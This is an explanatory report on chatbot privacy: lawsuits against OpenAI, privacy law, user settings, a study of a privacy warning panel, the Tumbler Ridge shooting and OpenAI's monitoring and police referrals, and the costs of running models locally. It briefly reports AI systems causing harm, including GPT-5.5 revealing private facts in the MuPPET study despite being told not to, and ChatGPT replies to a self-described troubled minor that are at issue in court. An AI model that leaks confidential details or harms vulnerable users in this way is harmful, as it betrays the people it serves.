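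Two lawsuits from 2026 accuse OpenAI of letting outsiders have conversations without users' permission. Both contain allegations, not findings.

In the first, a ChatGPT user alleges that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI asked a federal judge in Southern California to dismiss the suit in July (MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026)). It repeated the request in August, arguing that she had consented by accepting terms and a privacy policy that tell users their prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). If the judge accepts that argument, she will lose whether or not the disclosures happened.

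Two other users filed the second suit in September, as a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled people about how private ChatGPT is, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI has told the press that the reviewers see no usernames and that it tries to remove personal information. In October, another proposed class action accused the company of training on children's conversations without valid consent (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*).

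Accepting a privacy policy is weak evidence that someone knew what they were agreeing to. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, only 23.7% of users had read their assistant's policy or terms. Courts can hold people to terms they never read, but may first ask whether the company gave fair notice. In a privacy suit against xAI, the maker of Grok, a California federal judge found that the sign-up and chat screens did not display the terms conspicuously enough to bind the user to a clause about where to sue (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). That ruling concerned a different company and clause, but a judge could also ask whether OpenAI gave fair notice.

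### Which privacy laws apply

Whether American health privacy law protects information depends mostly on who holds it. HIPAA does not cover most consumer chatbots, so if a patient copies medical records into one, the law still protects the original but usually not the copy.

The Health Breach Notification Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fills part of this gap. It applies to companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and that exist mainly for the individual's own use. After a breach, such a company must notify the FTC and the people affected. Since 2024 the rule has stated expressly that a company's own unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach. An assistant connected to someone's medical records and fitness tracker fits the definition of a personal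 health record fairly well, but one that holds only what the user has typed probably doesn't. The rule does not limit what a company collects.

The FTC can also act against a company that breaks its promises. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it shared users' data with Facebook and others for advertising after promising to keep their health information private. The maker of an AI assistant would face the same risk if it trained on chats after a user had opted out, but users have less protection of this kind when a company promises little.

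Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots covers a chatbot that holds conversations like those with a licensed therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. The supplier may not sell or share what users type, with narrow exceptions, or use it to choose advertisements. This is close to contextual integrity, because the rules depend on the purpose and setting of the conversation. It is less clear whether the law covers ChatGPT or Claude, because their makers don't sell them as therapists, but many people reasonably believe that they help with depression or anxiety.

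The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data regardless of who holds it. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted health data to include information from which someone could infer a health condition, so the message about drinking would probably count. This is awkward for providers of general-purpose assistants, who cannot know in advance which messages will contain health data.

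European law is also stricter about telling people who will see their data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that a company must tell people this when it collects the data, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI must tell users about its contractors even if the contractors cannot see usernames.

### What each setting changes, and what it costs

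Opting out of training reduces the user's exposure without making the assistant less useful in the conversation, because the same model gives the same answer. It should also keep a chat away from reviewers who work on improving the model, though not from staff investigating abuse. It cannot remove anything a model has already learned.

Temporary chats aren't saved to the user's history, used for training or added to the assistant's memory. ChatGPT still keeps them for up to 30 days and Gemini for up to 72 hours, and the 2025 court order made OpenAI keep them much longer. Because the chat isn't saved to the history, someone who works out a plan for cutting down on drinking has to copy it elsewhere before closing the window, and the assistant won't have the plan to refer to the next week.

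Deleting a conversation does not always delete everything the provider has kept from it. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a user who deletes a conversation about their divorce may also have to delete a saved memory that they are divorced. Google keeps, for up to three years, copies of conversations that its reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes the originals. These copies are detached from the user's account.

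Turning memory off stops the assistant from using earlier conversations, but the provider still has them. This setting has the most obvious drawback for counselling, because in each session the user must explain the drinking, the divorce and the manager again or accept more general advice. The drawback may be smaller than it sounds, since memory did not make the adviser seem more useful in Google DeepMind's five-day trial. Memory might matter more over several months of counselling, though.

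Users can keep some continuity between chats. Willison quotes OpenAI's release notes on project-only memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on other conversations within one project but carries nothing from the project into chats outside it. A user could keep the conversations about drinking in one project so that they did not affect a request for a work email. OpenAI would still hold all the chats. Alternatively, a user can turn memory off, keep private notes, and paste a few lines from them at the start of each session. That takes more effort but lets the user decide each time what the assistant needs to know.

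Separating conversations matters more once an assistant writes to other people on the user's behalf. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) gave models memories about an invented employee, including private matters such as a health condition, and had them answer a coworker's question about work. Even with a note saying who should not learn the private facts, GPT-5.5 revealed them in 14.2% of one-to-one replies and 26.7% of replies to a group.

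ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, combines several of these protections. It is a separate space with its own memory, where users can connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said it would not train its main models on these conversations or carry health information from them into ordinary chats. Users therefore keep continuity within the health space and lose only the convenience of one assistant that can draw on all their information. But the space does not make OpenAI a healthcare provider under HIPAA or make conversations privileged in court. It also encourages people to share records they might never have typed out.

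### Conversations that users made public

A user can also expose a conversation by sharing it. ChatGPT and its competitors let people create a web link to a chat, and anyone who has the link can read it. In 2025 ChatGPT offered a checkbox that also let search engines find the page. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 conversations that Google had indexed. Some contained confidential contracts, and in others people were trying to understand their relationships.

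OpenAI removed the checkbox and called it a short-lived experiment. Its chief information security officer told 404 Media that users had to choose a chat to share and then tick the box. Many had apparently taken both steps without understanding the result.

Removing the checkbox could not delete copies that others had already made. A researcher found shared chats from several assistants on the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages (404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*). People who received a link may also have imported the conversation into their own history, where it can remain after the original user deletes it (Cape's *Who can see my ChatGPT conversations*).

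In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for *Chatbot Confessions*. They analysed what users had typed in 100,342 of them. They first used fixed search patterns to find and mask items such as email addresses, then ran an open-weight model on their own machines to look for details that need context, such as an employer or an illness. They detected private information in 8,131 conversations, or 8%. Most of it identified people or places, and only 3% concerned health.

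The 8% is probably too low. Three experts checked 200 conversations and found that the program had caught 69% of those with private information, and that 83% of the conversations it flagged did contain some. It also tended to mistake ordinary mentions of cities for personal locations. The low share for health is weak evidence about counselling, because people who confide in an assistant have less reason to publish the conversation.

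The results on length are more relevant to counselling. Among the 2,036 conversations in which the user had typed more than 15,000 characters, 20% contained private information, about two and a half times the rate in shorter ones. Longer conversations have more room for private details, so this alone does not show that people grew careless. But in the long conversations with private information, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users gradually lose awareness of privacy, but people may instead add names and addresses last, when they are finishing a letter or a CV. Either way, a warning shown only at the start of a conversation would come too early for most of these disclosures.

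### What users think the settings do

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances.

Few people use the settings that could protect these conversations. In the British survey, 28.9% of the 211 users knew that they could opt out of training, and 7.1% had done so. Deleting chats was the most common precaution, but only 31.3% had ever done it.

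Malki and colleagues also showed people mock-ups of the settings and asked what each one would do. For the training opt-out, 54% chose the correct answer, that the company would stop using their chats for future training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from their chats, and 10% thought the switch did nothing. Almost half expected that deleting their chats or their account would remove what the model had learned, either at once or within a few days. To be sure of removing it, a company would have to retrain the model, which is far too expensive to do for each request.

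These mistakes affect when people act. A user who believes that deletion works retroactively has no reason to hold anything back today. Users also have no reason to look for the opt-out setting if they think it is useless, although opting out does work from then on.

### Warning people before they send

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether a warning at the right moment changes what people type. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface that ran on GPT-4o, and asked ten computer science students to use it to summarise emails, search contracts and draft messages while thinking aloud. The students were asked to treat the invented personal details in the materials as real.

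Each student first used the ordinary interface. One to four days later, they did similar tasks with an added privacy panel. When a student pressed send, the panel held the message back and listed any names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. The student could replace each item with a label or a fake value, make some items vaguer, or send everything unchanged. The panel also had buttons for the training opt-out and memory, two settings that the ordinary interface kept in a menu.

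| What students did | Ordinary interface | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some details by hand | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Masked, faked or generalised details | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Used the training opt-out or turned memory off | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy in the first session, even though they had answered a survey about protecting sensitive information in chatbots at least a week earlier. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports the surveys they took before and after the sessions. Beforehand, all ten could name a way to protect themselves, usually leaving information out, but only three mentioned masking individual details. At least a week after the second session, all ten mentioned masking. Only two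 mentioned turning memory off and one mentioned the training opt-out, so the students mostly remembered the technique they had practised.

The students weighed privacy against accuracy and effort. They kept details they thought the chatbot needed, and one was relieved that removing some had not made the answer worse. Labels made it hard for the chatbot to tell two people apart. Fake names did too, because the panel gave everyone the same one, and the student would also have had to change them back in the reply. Memory was the setting they were least willing to give up. Seven students valued it for better answers or less typing, and only two turned it off, neither of whom seemed sure what would happen. In this copy of ChatGPT, turning memory off made the chatbot forget earlier messages even within the same conversation, so users lost much more than they would in the real product.

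The panel had two side effects that would matter in counselling. One student stopped masking details after opting out of training and turning memory off, reasoning that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise. But opting out only affects training, and his messages would still have reached the server in full. Students also relied on the panel to notice what was sensitive. The researchers had deliberately left health and financial details off its list. Five students noticed some of these details or suspected that the panel had missed something, but only one tried to remove them. A panel like this would not flag the message about drinking, and the user might take that to mean the message contained nothing sensitive.

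The study tested ten computer science students, so it cannot show how large the effect would be for other people. Everyone also used the panel in the second session, so practice or growing suspicion about the study's purpose may explain some of the change. None of the participants were upset or typing about their own lives. The people in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews who wanted immediate relief would probably have less patience with a pop-up.

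### What makes a control usable

Timing made the clearest difference in the Amherst experiment. The students already knew that privacy mattered and had the same two settings in a menu, but they acted only when the choice appeared between writing a message and sending it. Two students opened the panel's page of questions and answers about privacy, and one read part of it. For shared links, the equivalent moment is when the user creates the link, and the screen should show them the page as a stranger would see it.

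The default still has a strong influence when users are offered the choice at a good time. Five students kept the training setting on after the panel showed them the switch, and most of them gave no reason. One said she would opt out, but changed her mind after reading the description, which was modelled on ChatGPT's. Outside a laboratory, where users have to find the switch themselves, nearly everyone keeps the default. Since opting out doesn't worsen the answers users get, a default of no training would suit people who confide in an assistant, and those who want to contribute could still turn training on. The company would get less training data, which is presumably why training is usually on by default.

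One student said he would not normally mask anything but did so because it took a single click. He and another student found the panel tedious when it kept flagging names they didn't mind sharing, and both wanted it to remember their preferences. Rewriting messages automatically would save more effort but give users less say in deciding which details the assistant needs.

Users also need to see what they lose by turning a setting off and what the provider keeps anyway. They can't tell either from a switch labelled "memory". With a better label, someone turning memory off during a conversation about drinking would see that the assistant will not remember the conversation next week, that the company will still store it until the user deletes it, and that staff may read it if they suspect abuse or danger.

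## The Tumbler Ridge case: monitoring conversations for danger

A company that can read conversations can also notice that a user is in danger or is threatening someone else. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

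### What OpenAI knew and what it did

According to one of the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Staff then had to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken ChatGPT's usage rules and whether to refer her to the police. After the shooting, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had found a violation but not the "credible and imminent planning" it then required for a referral.

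Israel National News, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some employees urged OpenAI to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A warning from OpenAI might have prompted them to act again, or it might have made little difference.

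O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today. Under the new criteria, the company can identify a risk of imminent violence even if a user does not mention a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that this work had begun several months earlier, so OpenAI was probably already revising its rules before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. Sam Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

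More changes followed in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

### The lawsuits and the ruling on the logs

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April for failing to notify the police and for aiding and abetting the shooting. In September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in a San Francisco federal court. The British Columbia government is also suing for negligence.

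The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that neither the head of that department nor public relations played any part in the decision. The courts have not yet settled this dispute. The investigators' alleged view is compatible with O'Leary's account in one respect, because a threat can be credible without being imminent.

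The plaintiffs wanted to make Van Rootselaar's conversations public, and OpenAI and Altman wanted to keep them under seal. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against the company on 3 December 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). To keep the conversations sealed, OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual access to court records. Corley found that it had not done so, and that a blanket seal was especially inappropriate because the press had already revealed many of the conversations.

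OpenAI relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley held that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. The Milbank lawyers had also doubted that it does. Another court could still decide differently.

The company's other arguments were based on the continuing police investigation in Canada and British Columbia's privacy law. But the police had not asked for a seal, and the province opposed it. No person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions had been pending.

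Corley allowed only narrow redactions, all requested by the plaintiffs. They cover conversations with tactical or operational guidance on explosives and other weapons, and the parties have 14 days to meet about how to file those under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case. She ordered the release of the rest on 8 December.

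The user in this case was dead, and only the company defended the privacy of her chats, which it had its own reasons to keep secret. OpenAI's users were in much the same position when the newspapers demanded their conversations. But the public has a far stronger interest in reading the logs in this case, because they may show whether the company could have prevented the deaths.

### How monitoring works

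Monitoring begins with the model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT is trained to respond to suicidal intent with sympathy and to suggest a help line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. The model can do this without anyone else learning about the conversation.

Separate programs look for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among them. When one flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. A single alarming sentence can therefore expose much more of the user's activity to a reviewer. The reviewer may dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation.

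| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Help-line message | The user expresses suicidal intent | Only the user sees it |
| Alert to a parent | A teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress | The parent learns of the concern but cannot read the chat |
| Alert to a trusted contact | An adult who has chosen a contact appears to be at serious risk of self-harm | The contact learns that self-harm came up but gets no transcript |
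| Referral to police | A user poses an imminent and credible risk to others | Police learn of the threat and may receive the user's messages |

The trusted contact is the only one of these outsiders the user chooses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* sets out the steps. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team reviews the case before anything is sent and aims to finish within an hour, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*. Alerts to parents may be less dependable than described. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that they did not work.

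In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they have been drinking since their divorce will probably not trigger a help-line message, a human review or a police referral. If they add that they no longer want to live, ChatGPT should show them a help-line number, and a reviewer may read the conversation.

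Danger can also build up over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to consider later. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spanning several conversations, its measure of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. They also create another record of what users would most want to keep private. They are separate from ordinary memory, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time that it does not specify.

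### How many people show signs of danger

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. OpenAI warned that these early estimates could change considerably. If the 0.15% rate still held in September 2026, when ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, the first group would number 1.8 million.

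In a 2026 study, the research group Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing or role-play about suicide. Human reviewers and classifiers also have to judge whether a user writing about suicide in a story or role-play is in crisis.

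### Why most alarms would be false

Threats to other people are much rarer than suicidal thoughts, which makes them harder to detect reliably. Suppose that 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pose a real threat, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- It catches 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080 people who pose a real threat and misses 120.
- It wrongly flags 0.001 × 1,199,998,800, or about 1.2 million people.
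- The share of flagged people who pose a real threat is 1,080 ÷ 1,201,080, or 0.09%.

The detector produces about 1,100 false alarms for each real threat, even though it sounds accurate. Spending five minutes on each flagged person would take reviewers 100,000 hours a week, the work of 2,500 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up.

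Human review helps, but it would have to be extremely accurate for most referrals to be correct. If reviewers in this example recognised 90% of the real threats and mistook only 1% of the harmless people for dangerous ones, they would refer 972 real threats and about 12,000 harmless people to the police. More than nine in ten referrals would still be mistaken.

A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real threats. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same detector's flags would be correct far more often if it looked for people with suicidal plans, because there are many more of them. If 0.15% of users had such plans, about 57% of the people it flagged would have them.

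Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, gives the only recent total for actual referrals, which works out to about 15 a week. This is far fewer than in the example, so OpenAI either has a much higher threshold for referral or sees far fewer threats. The company did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges, so outsiders cannot estimate how often it was right. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

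### A therapist's duty to warn

Therapists faced the same problem long before chatbots. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain the student, and they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later the student killed her.

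In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. Many American states now impose a similar duty, while others permit therapists to break confidentiality but do not require it.

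OpenAI's referral rule makes a similar exception for danger to others, but it is the company's own rule, which it can change. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want courts to hold the company responsible for staying silent, as *Tarasoff* did with therapists.

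There are good reasons to hesitate before extending the duty. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what they meant, and normally explains the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment. A reviewer has only the text, which may be by a novelist or someone frightened by violent thoughts they would never act on. The therapist can also keep seeing the patient, whereas OpenAI may lose track of someone it bans, as it did when Van Rootselaar opened her second account.

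But the company also has advantages over a therapist. It can search everything a user has typed, and it can hire specialists to judge difficult cases. A duty to report only cases that trained staff had already judged credible would not require the company to report a million false alarms, but it might encourage the company to report doubtful cases for fear of being sued.

### Does monitoring save lives or keep people from seeking help?

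The case for monitoring is strongest for people who have told nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), was 29 when she confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. An alert might have given one of these people a chance to help. But OpenAI's current system for adults can alert someone only if the user has chosen a contact beforehand, and people who hide their suicidal thoughts from everyone close to them may be the least likely to do that.

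OpenAI says its referrals of threats to others are disrupting violent plots. One of the two news reports it cites concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The referral may have saved the child's life, but the farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. It is always hard to prove that someone would have carried out a crime, and harder when half of the conversation is missing.

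The opposing argument is that people who need help will say less, or stay away, if they think they could be reported to the police. The best evidence comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that changed their laws at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty for therapists to warn about potentially violent patients increased homicides by 5%. Such patients may have avoided treatment or hidden their thoughts, or therapists may have avoided taking them on. Other differences between the states could explain some of the increase, and chatbots differ from therapists, but the result means one cannot assume that more reporting makes people safer.

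Surveys of chatbot users give less support to this argument. Nearly all the British users whom Malki and colleagues surveyed suspected that staff might read their chats, and still used the assistants. But a survey of users leaves out anyone whom monitoring has driven away. People may also mind a call to the police much more than an employee reading their chat.

The two arguments conflict more over violence than over suicide. Showing someone a help-line message doesn't alert anyone else, and users pick their own trusted contact, so neither measure gives people much reason to hide what they feel. Someone planning to hurt others is unlikely to choose a person for OpenAI to warn, so protecting the victim means acting without the user's consent. That user can also switch to a local model, which no company monitors.

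## Running a model on one's own device

Someone who wants no company to store, review or monitor a conversation can run the model on their own machine. Suppose a person with depression wants to talk it through, and owns a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a recent phone. They would need an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Whether this is a good idea depends on how large a model the devices can hold, how fast it generates text, and how much worse it is than ChatGPT or Claude at this kind of conversation.

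### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers its developers set during training, and the device has to hold all of them in memory while the model runs. The memory they take in bytes is the number of parameters × the bits used for each ÷ 8. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB, which would fill this laptop's memory. At 4 bits each, the same model takes 4 GB.

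Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 is called quantisation, and is essentially rounding. In one common method, the software divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block a step size. It then stores each weight as a whole number of steps, from −8 to 7. If the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.42, one step is 0.42 ÷ 8 = 0.0525. A weight of 0.31 is 5.9 steps, so the software stores 6 and later reads back 0.315. For a weight of −0.12, it stores −2 and reads back −0.105.

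Rounding introduces a small error into every weight, which can make the answers worse. Google, which makes the open-weight Gemma models, reduces the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns to compensate. Google says these versions perform almost as well as the 16-bit originals.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. TWiT's *How to Run AI Models Locally on Your Mac* (2026) uses Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The download is 6.6 GB rather than the 4.5 GB the formula gives, probably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. ConfamNode's *Qwen3.5 9B quantized.w4a16* (2026), another 4-bit version of the same model, leaves the part that processes images and several others unrounded.

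The conversation needs memory too. For each token, some of the model's layers compute two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, and keep them so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation before writing the next token. This store is the key-value cache. According to the settings Qwen, Alibaba's model team, has published, the 9B model has 32 layers, of which 8 keep a full cache. Each of those has 4 key-value heads, which work in parallel, and each head stores 256 numbers for the key and 256 for the value. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

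2 × 8 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 bytes.

A conversation of 32,000 tokens (about 25,000 words, or several long evenings of typing) therefore needs about 1 GB. The other 24 layers use linear attention, which compresses the conversation so far into a fixed-size summary, taking about 50 MB in total. If all 32 layers kept a full cache, the same conversation would take 4.2 GB, nearly as much as the weights.

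The 9B model and a long conversation together need less than 8 GB of memory, so they fit on the 16 GB laptop with room for the operating system and a browser. An 8 GB laptop would not have enough memory for all of these.

### How fast it writes

To produce one token, the processor has to read all the weights it uses from memory, which normally takes longer than the arithmetic. The top speed is therefore the memory bandwidth (how much data the memory can deliver per second) divided by the bytes read per token. A recent ordinary laptop has a bandwidth of roughly 100 GB per second, so a model that reads 4 GB of weights per token could produce at most 25 tokens per second. The processor also reads the cache, so after 32,000 tokens the limit would fall to about 20 tokens per second.

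A model with 30 billion parameters is slower because the device has to read more parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this slowdown by using only some of its parameters for each token. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has 25.2 billion parameters, most of them in 128 groups called experts. For each token, it uses eight of these plus one shared expert, so the device reads 3.8 billion parameters. All 25.2 billion still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

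| Model, at 4 bits | Weights in memory | Read per token | Top speed at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 4 GB | 25 tokens a second |
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 15 GB | 6.7 tokens a second |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 12.6 GB | 1.9 GB | 53 tokens a second |

Even the 30-billion model can just about keep up with a reader, since it produces 6.7 tokens, or about five words, a second, and people read about four or five. But neither of the larger models fits comfortably on the 16 GB laptop. Google estimates that the mixture-of-experts model needs 14.4 GB, including some overhead but not the memory used by a conversation. With 24 or 32 GB of memory, that model would probably be the best choice of the three, since it is much faster than the 30-billion model and nearly as capable as Gemma's largest version.

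Many current models can also "think", or write out their reasoning before they answer. A thousand tokens of reasoning would take 40 seconds at 25 tokens a second and two and a half minutes at 6.7, which is a long wait for someone who has just said they can't get out of bed. Users can turn thinking off in Gemma 4.

Real speeds are often lower than these limits. Google's *Gemma 4* reports measured speeds for the family's E4B model, built for phones and light laptops, of 25 tokens a second on a laptop with a recent Intel chip and 101 on a MacBook Pro with the M4 Max. Multi-token prediction can exceed the speed given by the simple formula. A small extra model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, so the main model can produce more than one token each time it reads its weights.

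### On the phone

E4B has 8 billion parameters, but 3.5 billion of them are in lookup tables, from which the processor reads only a few entries per token. It therefore reads only about 4.5 billion parameters for each token. A version for phones stores some layers at 2 bits per parameter and needs about 2.5 GB of memory. In Google's tests, it wrote 25 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and 22 on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, and began its reply within a second. The smaller E2B needs 1.1 GB and wrote more than 50 tokens a second on both phones.

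A new, expensive phone is therefore fast enough, at least for short conversations. Reopening a long conversation may be slower, because the phone has to reprocess the old text if the app did not save the cache. The iPhone would take about 27 seconds to process 32,000 tokens at the prompt-reading speed Google measured. iPhones also come with Apple's own small model.

### What it costs and how hard it is to set up

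Setting up a local model is much easier than it used to be. A technology journalist had one running on a Windows laptop in about five minutes (Hunt, 2026, *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*). Mac users can follow TWiT's guide by installing the free app Ollama and typing one command to download Qwen 3.5 9B and start chatting. This setup needs no account or subscription and works offline after the download. The difficult part is knowing which of hundreds of models and file sizes will suit the machine.

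The software and the models are free, but memory has become expensive, largely because AI data centres buy so much of it. 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese report on forecasts by the market researcher IDC, has the average price of a PC rising about 20% in the first three quarters of 2026. IDC expected the average price in the fourth quarter to be 34.8% higher than a year earlier, and to rise another 15.7% in 2027. It expected the average phone to cost $586 in 2026, up 28.7%. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, gives IDC's forecast for 2027 as $682, about 50% more than in 2025. Part of this increase comes from cheap devices disappearing rather than from the same device costing more. IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028, according to Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*.

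Running a model locally costs nothing extra for someone who already has a suitable laptop. Among people who would need to buy one, those who use AI because they can't afford a therapist would find it hardest to afford. The free version of ChatGPT works on any phone with a browser. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Lee (2026) suggests that people without a powerful computer use an open-weight model hosted by a more private service, but they would then be trusting someone else's server again.

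### The gap on general tests

Google DeepMind's published scores show how much ability a user gives up by choosing a smaller Gemma. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions from many subjects. In the long-conversation test, the model has to find the right passage among eight similar ones in a text of about 128,000 tokens. The last row gives scores that the research group Epoch AI collected for GPT-5, the best server-hosted model of August 2025.

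| Model | Runs on | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Phone | 43.4% | 60.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Phone or light laptop | 58.6% | 69.4% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16 GB laptop | 78.8% | 77.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 GB laptop | 84.3% | 85.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5 | Company's server | 85% | 87% | – |

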